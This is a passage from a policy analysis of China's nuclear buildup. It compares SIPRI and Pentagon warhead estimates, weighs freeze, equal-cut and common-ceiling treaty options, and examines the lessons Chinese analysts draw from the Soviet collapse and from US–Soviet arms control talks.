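| 2026, or latest | Low 600s | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The Pentagon's latest estimate of China's arsenal, from its December 2025 report, covers the period through 2024. The arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020 by the Pentagon's count but not quite doubled by SIPRI's, because SIPRI started from a higher number.

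Nobody outside China can count its warheads directly. In *World nuclear forces*, SIPRI's annual survey, Kristensen and Korda (2026) start from the missiles, submarines and bombers seen in satellite images and at parades. They estimate how many warheads each type carries and consider how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium China has probably produced. The Pentagon also has secret intelligence but seldom publishes its evidence.

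The two estimates are not fully independent. Kristensen and Korda also write the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' survey of Chinese forces with two colleagues, so its figure of 620 warheads is the same estimate. Kristensen and colleagues admit that they can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 from the forces they see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says that more than 100 of those silos contain missiles, but a search of commercial satellite images found no sign of widespread loading. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) nevertheless refers to "hundreds" of loaded missiles.

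The Chinese defense ministry dismissed SIPRI's findings in June 2026. Its spokesman Chen Xi told foreign critics to stop "unfounded speculations", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). He gave no figure of his own.

Forecasts are even less certain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Kristensen and colleagues think it extrapolated from the growth of 2019 to 2023. The arsenal grew from about 200 to 500 warheads in those four years, or 75 a year, which would give 1,025 by 2030 and 1,400 by 2035 if it continued. But the Pentagon says production slowed in 2024, and SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 warheads during 2025. To have 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to return to adding about 76 a year.

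American intelligence has both overestimated and underestimated the growth of China's arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, several times the number China actually had that year. More recent forecasts were too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". The supply of nuclear material sets some limit on the arsenal's size. Kristensen and colleagues think China's stocks, about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, could support roughly 1,000 warheads. A much larger arsenal would require new production.

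### A freeze, an equal cut and a common ceiling

A three-way treaty could freeze all three countries' arsenals at their current size, cut each by the same percentage or set the same maximum for all. The table below applies these limits to SIPRI's figures for January 2026. The last row is the offer that Trump attributed to China on the morning of the Shenzhen summit.

| Limit | United States (3,700) | Russia (4,400) | China (620) | US warheads for each Chinese one |
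|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Keeps 3,700 | Keeps 4,400 | Keeps 620 | 6 |
| Cut of 50 percent | Gives up 1,850 | Gives up 2,200 | Gives up 310 | 6 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | Gives up 2,700 | Gives up 3,400 | May add 380 | 1, if China builds to the limit |
| Ceiling of 620 | Gives up 3,080 | Gives up 3,780 | Gives up nothing | 1 |
| China stops, US cuts 2,000 | Gives up 2,000 | Not mentioned | Keeps 620 | 2.7 |

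A freeze would most constrain the country whose arsenal is growing, even though no one would have to dismantle anything. China would forgo the 380 warheads the Pentagon expects it to add by 2030. The United States could still become more threatening by loading some of its stored warheads onto missiles. It has 1,930 in storage, three times China's whole arsenal. Under a freeze proposed by the Arms Control Association, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would keep their forces at their present size and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers. China would gain a limit on American deployments in return for its restraint, but the United States would keep its sixfold lead.

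Under an equal percentage cut, the United States would scrap six warheads for every Chinese one. But China plans only to retaliate, so the number of warheads it would have left after an attack matters more to it than the number each side scraps. If each country halved its arsenal and a tenth of the remaining warheads survived a first strike, the United States would have 185, Russia 220 and China 31. The cut would also return China's arsenal to roughly its 2020 size, which its planners evidently thought was too small.

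A common ceiling would instead favor China. At 1,000 warheads each, the United States would give up 73 percent of its stockpile and Russia 77 percent, while China could keep building. Washington also objects because it has to deter both Russia and China. Together they now have 5,020 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States. Under a ceiling of 1,000, they would have twice as many as the United States, and the two governments already issue joint statements against American missile defense.

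Beijing is therefore right that a freeze or an equal cut would preserve American superiority, but a common ceiling would leave the United States outnumbered, as Washington says. Chinese officials who say the largest arsenals must shrink first are asking for something close to a common ceiling, reached in stages and with no promise about where China would stop. The offer Trump described was more balanced because China would at least stop building. But 2,000 warheads are 54 percent of the American stockpile, and Trump said the day after the summit that he would find it difficult to cut the arsenal in half, according to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026).

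How China's arsenal compares with the American and Russian ones depends on what a treaty counts. The United States also has 1,342 retired warheads that it has not yet dismantled, more than twice China's total, so China would probably want proof that the United States had destroyed any warheads it gave up. A limit on warheads deployed with missiles and bombers would hardly affect China, which SIPRI thinks may have 34 of them, compared with 1,770 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia. A limit on launchers for intercontinental missiles would affect China much more, because it has about 475, counting silos that may be empty, while the United States has 400 such missiles.

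### Why China is building

What China would accept in exchange for a limit on its nuclear weapons depends on why it wants them. Its leaders have not explained their motives, so outsiders have to infer them from what China builds and when.

China's wish to be able to retaliate despite American missile defenses explains the silos fairly well. All three fields are deep inside China, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, and they give an attacker 320 more targets to hit. China has also launched early-warning satellites, which would give it a chance to fire before its missiles were destroyed. Silo construction began by March 2020, five years before Trump announced Golden Dome, so that project cannot have caused the buildup, although older American defenses may have. Kristensen and colleagues cast some doubt on the need for so many silos. They think even a large nuclear power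 could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it hides in mountain tunnels.

Some of China's nuclear weapons cannot reach the United States, so American missile defense does not explain them. China has perhaps 100 warheads for regional missiles, and the Pentagon thinks it is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. Such weapons would make more sense in a war over Taiwan. In a 2022 paper for Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favors military restraint, Lyle Goldstein argued that China is building up its arsenal so that the United States cannot coerce it, especially over Taiwan. He wrote that a larger force would discourage Washington from using nuclear weapons if it were losing a war.

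This does not require China to strike first. In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Zhao writes that Chinese strategists expect to have the stronger conventional forces in East Asia and the weaker nuclear ones. They would have good reason to keep a war there conventional, but they worry that the United States might turn to nuclear weapons because its position would be the reverse. Zhao finds no clear evidence for some American analysts' suspicion that Beijing wants to exploit an advantage in short-range nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues assign more than 400 of the 620 warheads to intercontinental missiles, which also suggests that the force is mainly meant to deter the United States itself.

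Zhao himself puts more weight on politics. He says China's leaders believe that Washington exploits weakness and that a stronger arsenal will make it treat China as a peer and leave Taiwan and the Communist Party's rule alone. He points out that Beijing made its clearest commitment to faster expansion in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked China's political system during the pandemic. American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 reminded Chinese strategists what can happen to weaker governments.

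Fear for the regime may explain why China sped up its buildup, but probably not why it started. Workers were already digging silos a year before the commitment Zhao cites, and Zhang traces the decision on the size of the force to 2015 and 2016. Evidence about what the leaders believe is also scarce. According to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao says many top Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy.

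Status is the hardest motive to test. China displayed several nuclear missiles for the first time at a parade in September 2025, as a country seeking prestige might. But such a country would presumably also boast about its silos, which Beijing hardly mentions. An essay in China Books Review offers more mundane explanations, including imitation of other nuclear powers, pressure from China's arms industry and the intuition of leaders such as Mao and Xi. These could keep a program growing after it had met its original military purpose.

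China seems to have begun expanding its arsenal mainly so that it could survive an attack, and to have built its regional weapons mainly because of Taiwan. A desire for political leverage would help explain why China shows so little interest in stopping. If survival were the only concern, limits on American interceptors might persuade Beijing to accept a ceiling on its arsenal. If its leaders also believe that warheads make Washington treat China with more respect, they would want political assurances too, which are harder to write into a treaty.

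### Whether growth brings talks nearer

The argument that China's arsenal is too small for it to join the talks was stronger in 2020. The United States then had 18 warheads for every Chinese one, including retired weapons, and it now has eight. China's arsenal was about the size of France's, and nobody was pressing France to join the talks. China now has 620 warheads, more than France and Britain's combined 515. If it reaches 1,000, it will have about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia, by SIPRI's estimates.

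A quarter is still a large gap, which is a reasonable ground for refusing equal cuts but a poor one for refusing to talk at all. Negotiators could set different limits for different countries, or start with launchers, of which China no longer has a small number. China also weakens its case by asking the others to reduce their arsenals while enlarging its own and refusing to say when it will stop.

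The Soviet precedent suggests that a larger arsenal could eventually make China readier to bargain, since Moscow negotiated seriously over weapons only as it approached parity. But if Beijing waits for parity in warheads, serious talks are a long way off. Trump predicted, IANS reports, that China could catch up with the United States within 10 years. That would require about 310 new warheads a year, four times the 75 a year underlying the Pentagon's forecast. At the Pentagon's pace, China would reach parity in about 2067. Two reactors that China is building could produce some 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads if each used the amount assumed in the estimate for 1,000 warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use.

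The growth of China's arsenal is making the other nuclear powers less willing to accept limits. Advocates of a larger American force cite the Chinese silos as a reason to load more warheads onto existing missiles. Zhao's *Foreign Affairs* essay describes a cycle in which China's refusals convince Americans that negotiation is useless, the United States adds weapons and interceptors, and Beijing concludes that it needs still more weapons. He also thinks China's leaders believe the buildup is working, because Washington has become more careful about Taiwan since Trump returned to office. Xi's purges have left few generals willing to risk supporting something as unpopular as arms control.

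Even the promise made in Shenzhen may not mean much. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* that Beijing uses the prospect of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions from Washington. The 2024 suspension fits that description, although it did not stop the arms sales to Taiwan. The five recognized nuclear powers have also held a regular dialogue since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

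Zhao suggests starting with something smaller than a limit on total arsenals. Trump and Xi would begin by discussing what would convince each country that the other will not use nuclear weapons first. If that went well, the United States could limit the short-range nuclear weapons it might deploy in Asia in return for similar limits on China's. This would avoid the argument over unequal totals and address the weapons most likely to matter in a war over Taiwan. But China would have to reveal how many of its DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, have a nuclear role, and it has never even hinted at the number.

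## What Chinese analysts learned from the Soviet collapse

Any Chinese official who considers an arms race with the United States, or a treaty to avoid one, knows that the Soviet Union tried both and collapsed. The Chinese Communist Party has studied the collapse since it happened in December 1991. In 1996 Jiang Zemin called for research into its deeper causes. Vassallo reports in *China Eyes the Soviet Demise* that Xi Jinping later commissioned his own large study while he headed the Central Party School, which trains senior officials.

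Accounts of what the Chinese learned often combine three claims: that an arms race with a richer rival ruins the economy, that Moscow weakened itself by making concessions in arms control, and that contact with the West loosened the party's hold on Soviet society. A government that fears the cost of a race should build few weapons and might welcome a treaty that let both sides build fewer, but one that thinks concessions helped to sink the Soviet Union should refuse the treaty. It therefore matters which Chinese writers have made which claims. Jie Li (2018), in *The 1990s Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse*, complains that Western scholars have spread many myths about Chinese research on the collapse.

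### The cost of racing a richer country

The argument about cost is the best documented of the three. Zuo Fengrong, who teaches at the Central Party School and has written on Soviet foreign policy, surveys thirty years of Chinese work in *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union*. She describes two camps. Historians of the Soviet Union, who work mainly from Russian sources, blame the Soviet system, while specialists in Marxist theory blame Mikhail Gorbachev and a loss of belief.

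Zuo cites three historians who made the case against arms racing: Jiang Changbin and Lu Nanquan, who edited a 1999 book on the deeper causes of the collapse, and Shen Zhihua, who edited a three-volume history in 2009. They argue that Moscow put everything into overtaking the capitalist countries in heavy industry and weapons, and that the race with the United States became "a severe drag on the people's standard of living". The Soviet Union reached military parity, but from the 1970s its citizens spent more and more time in line for basic goods, and they stopped believing in a party that could not supply them. In this account, the arms race destroyed the Soviet Union through public anger, while the state could still afford missiles.

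In *U.S., Russian Nuclear Remarks Challenge Chinese Posture*, Zhao (2017) applied the argument to China's own weapons. Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin had just promised to strengthen their nuclear arsenals, and some Chinese commentators wanted China to match the American arsenal. Zhao answered that the Soviet Union had ended up "economically broken", which confirmed Chinese leaders' judgment that building too many nuclear weapons can weaken a country.

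Those leaders had reached that judgment well before 1991. As Zhao pointed out in his 2024 report, China did not greatly enlarge its nuclear force after Ronald Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983, eight years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse seems to have given Chinese leaders a new argument for a policy they already had. They also applied it to the whole military budget. Responsible Statecraft (2020) reports that China had kept military spending at about 2 percent of national output every year since 1988, partly because its leaders believed that excessive spending had contributed to the Soviet collapse.

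Nobody knows exactly how heavily military spending burdened the Soviet economy. Xu Ruojie and Wang Siyu (2024), in *竞争性战略对大国军事安全竞争的引导与塑造*, a study of American strategy in the late Cold War, write that true figures for Soviet military spending and output are still unavailable, and they therefore reject the American claim that Reagan brought the Soviet Union down. Xu works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so at least some scholars at state institutions resist an account that makes the United States look all-powerful.

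Simple arithmetic still shows that the Soviet defense burden must have been large. In his 2021 Bloomberg column *China Can't Win an Arms Race With the US*, the political scientist Minxin Pei notes that even at its peak the Soviet economy was less than half the size of the American one. The United States spent about 6 percent of its output on defense at the height of Reagan's buildup, so the Soviet Union would have needed to spend at least 12 percent of its own output to match American spending.

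Most of this money probably did not go to nuclear weapons. The Strategist's *The China threat and lessons from the collapse of the Soviet Union* (2021) counts 12,000 strategic warheads at the end of the Soviet Union, but also 260 divisions, 50,000 tanks, 7,000 combat aircraft and 370 submarines. The Soviet example is a better argument against matching the entire American military than against adding a few hundred warheads, so Chinese supporters of a larger nuclear arsenal could accept the historians' account of Soviet military spending and still favor expansion.

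### Whether Reagan forced the pace

In a Chinese account of the Soviet collapse, Xu and Wang study what the Pentagon called "competitive strategy", which Andrew Marshall began to develop at RAND in 1972 and later promoted as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. It aimed to find areas where the United States had a lasting advantage and draw the Soviet Union into competing there, at a higher cost to itself. Their account is more careful than the popular story that Reagan bankrupted Moscow with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for a missile shield.

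Xu and Wang call this "a typical strategic trap" and divide it into four steps. The United States first threatened something Moscow had to protect. It then steered the Soviet response toward expensive or inefficient weapons, built a lead Moscow could not close, and kept up the pressure until Soviet policy changed. SDI was useful as a lure even though much of the technology did not exist yet. According to Xu and Wang, American planners knew from intelligence that Soviet officers worried about falling behind in electronics, and deliberately exaggerated the American lead.

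They write that the Soviet Union began putting extensive resources into this contest in 1983, but they give no Soviet figures and say that no reliable ones exist. Their chronology also counts against the view that Reagan was the main cause. The Pentagon turned to competitive strategy because Soviet forces had grown so much during the 1970s, so Moscow had taken on most of its burden before he became president.

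SDI certainly alarmed Soviet leaders. Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative* that historians have paid too little attention to their fear that the United States might use the system to attack with "space-strike weapons". But Soviet leaders did not have to build a shield of their own in response. Decoys and additional warheads cost much less, and the Soviet Union also sought limits on defenses in arms control talks. Chinese writers have good grounds for saying that military spending hurt the Soviet economy, but there is little evidence that Reagan's program caused much of that spending.

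### The claim about Soviet concessions

The second claim comes from an American source. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that leading PLA strategists believe Soviet arms control concessions weakened Moscow's position and contributed to its decline. McGuire led US policy on China and AI in Joe Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, so he may well have seen Chinese texts that support this. But he doesn't name an author, text or date.

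He says the same strategists view arms control as a "struggle", and Hiim and Trøan did trace that view to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. But their summary of a decade of Chinese assessments does not mention Soviet concessions. Excerpts from the textbook translated by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) explain the superpowers' change of course differently and do not describe Moscow as losing a negotiation. According to them, both countries reached a balance of terror, had to accept that a nuclear war "has no winner", and chose to control their motives for using nuclear weapons.

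Xu and Wang come closer to the view McGuire describes, although they are civilians. They write that Reagan combined heavy pressure with well-timed "strategic reassurance". He sought agreement on nuclear arms control, urged Soviet leaders to give up central planning and cultivated a personal relationship with Gorbachev. In their account, he did this to keep a contest that the United States was winning from turning into a war. They are suspicious of arms control, but they attribute the damage to the race that continued during the talks and do not say that Moscow conceded too much. Wu views the same negotiations much more favorably in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*.

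The claim about concessions may be common in untranslated Chinese military writing. On the available evidence, it is a plausible report by a knowledgeable American who also wants Washington to put "maximum pressure" on China. That evidence does not establish the claim as PLA doctrine.

### How Washington used the START talks

Serious historical work supports the suspicion that the United States used arms control to gain an advantage. Cameron (2025) argues in the Texas National Security Review article *Negotiating Primacy* that Washington used the talks that produced the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to tip the nuclear balance against Moscow.

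The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted strategic stability but meant different things by it. The idea goes back mainly to the American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. By their standard, a treaty should limit any weapon that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, including accurate missiles and missile defenses. The Soviet position in the talks was close to this standard. The Reagan administration applied the idea mainly to the Soviet Union's large land-based missiles and played down the similar dangers of new American weapons.

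The composition of the two arsenals explains why this mattered so much. By American estimates for 1980, which Cameron cites, the two countries had placed their strategic warheads as follows:

| Share of strategic warheads, 1980 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On land-based intercontinental missiles | 75 percent | 24 percent |
| On submarines | 20 percent | 50 percent |

Suppose a treaty halved the warheads on land-based missiles and limited nothing else. The same rule would cut the Soviet Union's strategic warheads by 37.5 percent and the United States' by only 12 percent. The remaining Soviet warheads would also be more vulnerable, because most would still sit in silos that accurate American missiles could destroy. The real treaty was more complicated and limited weapons of every kind, but Cameron concludes that it concentrated on the Soviet missiles Washington feared most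 and left advanced American weapons relatively unrestricted.

American negotiators had started doing this before Reagan. Cameron draws on recent research finding that, in the talks of the 1970s, Washington tried to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while protecting its own lead in technology. In 1970 the United States became the first country to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, and the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons did not restrict such warheads. Other historians view START more favorably. Cameron names Michael Krepon, who treats the treaty as part of arms control's most successful period.

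Chinese suspicion of American motives in these talks is therefore reasonable, and Beijing has a practical reason to study the talks. About two-thirds of China's estimated warheads are assigned to land-based intercontinental missiles, close to the Soviet share. A treaty that treated such missiles as uniquely dangerous would hurt China in the same way, even if it set the same limits for everyone.

The further claim, that concessions contributed to the Soviet decline, has much less support. Gorbachev signed START in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, so the treaty's cuts cannot have caused the collapse. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came early enough to have contributed, and it required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States, but those missiles had not eased shortages in Soviet shops or kept the Baltic republics in the union.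 American technology and Moscow's reliance on silos had made Soviet forces vulnerable before the talks began. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union would have faced the same American weapons with no limit on their number.

Moscow had also tried refusing to compromise. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, rejected his diplomats' proposals on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States then deployed its own in Western Europe. A Chinese reader could just as well conclude that the Soviet Union bargained too late, when it had little left to trade.

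### Contact with the West and the loss of belief

The explanation that now dominates in China is that Soviet leaders let hostile ideas into the country and lost the will to defend the party. Weapons play little part in this account. Older Chinese texts call the ideological danger "peaceful evolution", a Western strategy to change communist states from within. The newer term is "historical nihilism", which means denying the achievements of the party and its heroes.

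Li Shenming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has done much to promote this view. In 2011 he edited a book on the fall of the Soviet party, and in 2013 he made a documentary that blames Nikita Khrushchev and Gorbachev for the collapse. In 2019 the academy's World Socialism Research Center produced a five-part film for party members on historical nihilism. A different 94-minute film about the collapse was shown to ordinary party officials in early 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*.

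Xi Jinping has endorsed this explanation. In December 2012, a month after becoming party leader, he said that an important reason for the collapse was that Soviet "ideals and beliefs had been shaken". He has often noted that the Soviet party took power with 200,000 members, defeated Hitler with 2 million and lost power with 20 million. A 2013 internal party document revived an old warning about Western "smokeless warfare".

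These writers blame Gorbachev's program of openness, democratization and "new thinking", and seldom criticize détente by name. But "new thinking" also described the foreign policy under which he signed the arms agreements of 1987 and 1991. Someone who regards the whole program as a betrayal has little reason to admire the treaties that came out of it. This may be the most likely way for the official account of the collapse to lead to distrust of arms control, though the translated texts do not spell out that inference.

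Chinese historians have challenged the emphasis on Western influence. Han Kedi concluded in a 2011 book on the United States and the Soviet collapse that the main causes were internal, and that Soviet problems had given Washington crises to exploit. Zuo agrees that contact with the West damaged faith in socialism, but she attributes this to Soviet citizens seeing how much Western shops had to sell once more of them could travel. She also thinks Soviet reforms failed partly because of bad relations with rich countries, since reform without opening up could not make progress. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union needed earlier and more extensive détente.

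The choice between these explanations has depended on politics as much as on evidence. On his 1992 tour of southern China, Deng Xiaoping used the Soviet example to argue for faster economic reform. Vassallo contrasts this with Xi's tour of the same region twenty years later, when Xi used the example to demand ideological discipline. Vassallo believes the collapse was largely an accident, and that leaders drew from it whatever lesson they needed at the time. In January 2021 Xi gave a different explanation, blaming a Soviet party that had become a privileged group cut off from the people.

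This change has left fewer people in China in a position to repeat the historians' warning about arms racing, though the warning has not been refuted. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, writes in *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues, 2023) that Chinese scholars in the 1990s studied how military spending strained the Soviet budget, but that such research no longer takes place. Zuo also finds that work on the collapse has slowed since 2014 and that the Marxist theorists have more influence on the public.

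### Whether Beijing is repeating the Soviet mistake

For decades China could heed the warning about cost while distrusting treaties, because it kept its arsenal small and spent little on it without signing any limit on its numbers. It still refuses negotiated limits, but with its recent buildup it no longer restrains itself as it did in 2017, when Zhao wrote in defense of a small arsenal.

Pei has argued for years that Beijing is ignoring what its own researchers found. In a 2018 column for Project Syndicate, he credited the party with learning that its rule depends on economic growth. But he warned that it was entering an unsustainable arms race with the United States and spending heavily on a few foreign friends, as Moscow had.

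Pei quantified this in the Bloomberg column, written after the United States agreed to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. China's economy was about 70 percent as large as America's, so China could conceivably match the United States alone, but not the United States, Japan, India and Australia together, whose combined output of $30 trillion was twice China's. If those four spent 3 percent of their output on defense, they would have $900 billion a year, compared with the $250 billion China spent in 2020. Pei advised Beijing to settle disputes with its neighbors and to copy the rules Moscow and Washington used to avoid accidental clashes.

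By his figures, China was also far from the Soviet position. It was spending 1.7 percent of its output of about $15 trillion on defense. Matching the full $900 billion would have taken 6 percent, roughly the American burden under Reagan and half of the minimum calculated above for the Soviet Union. That would hurt an economy with an aging population but would not obviously ruin it. The scenario also assumes that Japan would triple the share it then spent on defense, and that China would have to match its rivals dollar for dollar to be safe.

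More recently, Pei has described Chinese strategy as more careful. In *China's Emerging Grand Strategy* (2026), he suggests that Chinese analysts broadly agree on three Soviet mistakes: resisting economic reform, which left Moscow unable to pay for the arms race; cutting itself off from world trade; and challenging the United States everywhere at once. He thinks that since the 2018 trade war Beijing has planned to avoid the last two by preserving foreign trade and concentrating on fewer goals. He also sees the influence of Mao, who wrote that the weaker side in a protracted war should build up its strength slowly and never stake the country on one decisive battle.

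Even so, Pei says it remains unclear what Chinese leaders have really learned, because the subject is so politicized. Xi has often spoken about a "new cold war" but rarely about the lessons of the old one, apart from the ideological ones. In 2019 Shen Zhihua published *Lessons from the Cold War*, a volume of fifteen essays commissioned by an office of the party's propaganda department, which suggests that someone near the top wanted to hear from historians again.

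The claim that Beijing has forgotten the cost of arms races is therefore too strong. Overall military spending was still modest on Pei's own figures, and missiles are cheap compared with fleets and armies. A better criticism is that the nuclear buildup has no announced limit, and the Soviet Union did not know in advance how many weapons would be too many. Chinese state media prefer to apply the Soviet comparison to the United States. *Lesson of Soviet Union's collapse 'helps China develop socialism successfully'* (Yang and Chen 2021), published in the nationalist *Global Times* in December 2021, on the thirtieth anniversary of the collapse, reported an expert's view that the United States was repeating the Soviet path.

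### AI as a possible trap

It is hard to find Chinese analysts who explicitly argue that the United States is using AI to lure China into a ruinous technology race, as it may have done to the Soviet Union. Xu and Wang come closest. They want to help a rising country avoid being trapped, and they observe that younger American strategists are trying to apply competitive strategy to AI, quantum technology and space. However, the case they examine in detail is Reagan's contest with Moscow.

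They also list the conditions that make a field suitable for such a trap. The table uses these conditions to compare AI with missile defense, but its judgments are approximate and are not theirs.

| Condition for a good trap | Missile defense and the Soviet Union | AI and China |
|---|---|---|
| The country setting it has a clear lead | Yes, in electronics | Yes, in advanced chips |
| The rival cares a great deal, but not enough to go to war | Yes | Probably |
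| The race does not harm the country that starts it | Mostly true | Doubtful, since the cost and the dangers are shared |
| The rival gains little from its effort | Yes | No, because AI has many civilian uses |
| The rival cannot afford to stay out | Doubtful, since decoys were cheaper | Yes |

The fourth condition matters most. A laser built to shoot down missiles adds nothing to the civilian economy, whereas a data center can serve hospitals and factories as well as the army. China could overspend on AI and still get something useful from it. The comparison with the Soviet Union would be much stronger if the returns were small, or if Beijing took the money from consumers, as Moscow did.

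Chinese writers on AI mostly draw the opposite conclusion from American spending. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a study commissioned by China's science ministry, Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025) see Stargate, the huge AI infrastructure program the United States announced in January 2025, as an attempt to secure American technological dominance. They recommend that China respond with more research money, support for its companies and recruitment of talent from abroad. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes about the Thucydides trap, the supposed tendency of rising and established powers to go to war. She thinks shared supply chains and common risks make a purely hostile AI race unlikely, but she too wants China to strengthen its own technology.

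Another part of Soviet history may explain why Chinese analysts are not more worried about spending too much. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) describes how the Soviet Union bought and stole computer technology instead of creating its own, while an American-led coalition embargoed sales to it. Reagan then openly displayed computer-dependent weapons that threatened the Soviet advantage in numbers. A Chinese planner thinking of that race would be more afraid of investing too little than too much.

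## Chinese scholars who want to learn from US–Soviet negotiations

Some Chinese scholars think the US–Soviet negotiations have practical lessons for China. Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University and now at Tsinghua, made the fullest case in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs Review*, a China Foreign Affairs University journal supervised by the Foreign Ministry. He pointed out that China had joined multilateral arms control talks but had never bargained with a single rival as Washington and Moscow did. He expected China's growing forces to soon make some kind of arms control hard to avoid, and he wanted the government to prepare.

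### Leaders agree on a framework first

American and Soviet leaders usually decided which weapons to discuss, how to restrict them and roughly how to check compliance. Their delegations then settled the numbers, ranges and inspection procedures. At Vladivostok in November 1974, for example, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, including no more than 1,320 missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Their diplomats were supposed to turn this agreement into a treaty, SALT II.

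Jimmy Carter abandoned the Vladivostok framework and asked for deeper cuts. Wu says the new Democratic administration did not want to inherit a Republican agreement, and that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was obsessed with outdoing Henry Kissinger. As a result, the two sides finished SALT II only near the end of Carter's term and missed the chance to improve relations with a quick agreement.

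By this standard, the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 was not a framework, because it did not specify which weapons to discuss or how to restrict them. Negotiators for the three countries would have to start without the instructions that American and Soviet delegations usually had.

Wu's most revealing example concerns the talks that produced the ABM Treaty and SALT I. Richard Nixon's National Security Council considered four plans:

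| Plan | Offensive missiles | Missile defense sites for each country | Several warheads on one missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capped at the American total | 12 | Allowed |
| 2 | Capped at the American total | 1 | Allowed |
| 3 | Capped at the American total | 1 | Banned |
| 4 | Large cuts | 1 | Allowed |

Kissinger preferred the second plan, but he wanted to protect Nixon from critics at home who favored disarmament. He therefore suggested that Nixon first offer the third or fourth plan, with a demand for on-site inspections that he knew Moscow would never accept. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides based the 1972 agreements on the second plan.

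The story gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that an American demand for inspections may be meant to fail. It also shows a drawback of refusing every inspection. Moscow's refusal was predictable, so Kissinger could appear generous at no risk. The United States had already tested missiles with several warheads and the Soviet Union had not, so the ban in the third plan might have suited Moscow. But Wu says neither government really intended to give up the technology.

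### Using talks to restrict a rival's strengths

Wu says openly that one purpose of arms control is to limit an opponent's military power, preserve one's own and steer the competition toward areas where one has an advantage. The United States spent decades trying to restrict large Soviet land-based missiles. The Soviet SS-19 could carry three times the payload of the American Minuteman III, and the SS-18 seven times, so a limit on the number of missiles alone would still have let the Soviet Union deliver more or bigger warheads. Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator, attacked the Vladivostok agreement for this reason.

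Negotiators could also steer a rival toward different weapons without naming those weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty allows each country 1,200 missiles with several warheads each, of which no more than 800 may be on land. A country that has reached both limits may replace a land-based missile with a submarine missile, but not the reverse. Wu says the SALT II limits steered the Soviet Union in this way.

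Moscow tried to restrict American missile defenses, with less success. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of Reagan's missile shield to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Over the next few years the Soviet Union stopped insisting that cuts in offensive weapons be linked to limits on missile defense. New START mentioned the link only in its preamble, and Russia added a separate statement that it might withdraw if American defenses threatened it.

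This record should discourage Chinese experts who want limits on American missile defense. Washington accepted strict limits in 1972, but Wu notes that Congress had not planned to fund a large defensive system anyway. In return, the United States got a limit on a Soviet force that was growing by about 200 missiles a year. Donald Trump has made Golden Dome a priority, so he would give up more than Nixon did.

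The Cold War treaties are a more encouraging precedent for a country that wants different limits for different arsenals. SALT I allowed the United States 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea and the Soviet Union 2,347, or 37 percent more. Senator Henry Jackson was furious, and he added a requirement to the Senate's approval that future treaties rest on equality. When Gorbachev proposed at Reykjavik to cut all strategic weapons by half, the Americans objected that the Soviet Union would still have more warheads, and China would reject an equal percentage cut now for much the same reason. The two sides eventually agreed on equal ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers.

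### Bargaining at home

Negotiators also have to bargain with their own governments, and Wu thinks this is often harder and more important than dealing with the other side. In the 1960s US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that missile defense was worth building, because the Soviet Union could cancel it out with cheaper offensive missiles. The military and Congress wanted it anyway. In September 1967 McNamara announced a compromise, a limited system against future Chinese missiles, which the military regarded as a first step toward one against the Soviet Union. Chinese experts will see a similarity to American assurances that current interceptors are meant only for North Korea and Iran.

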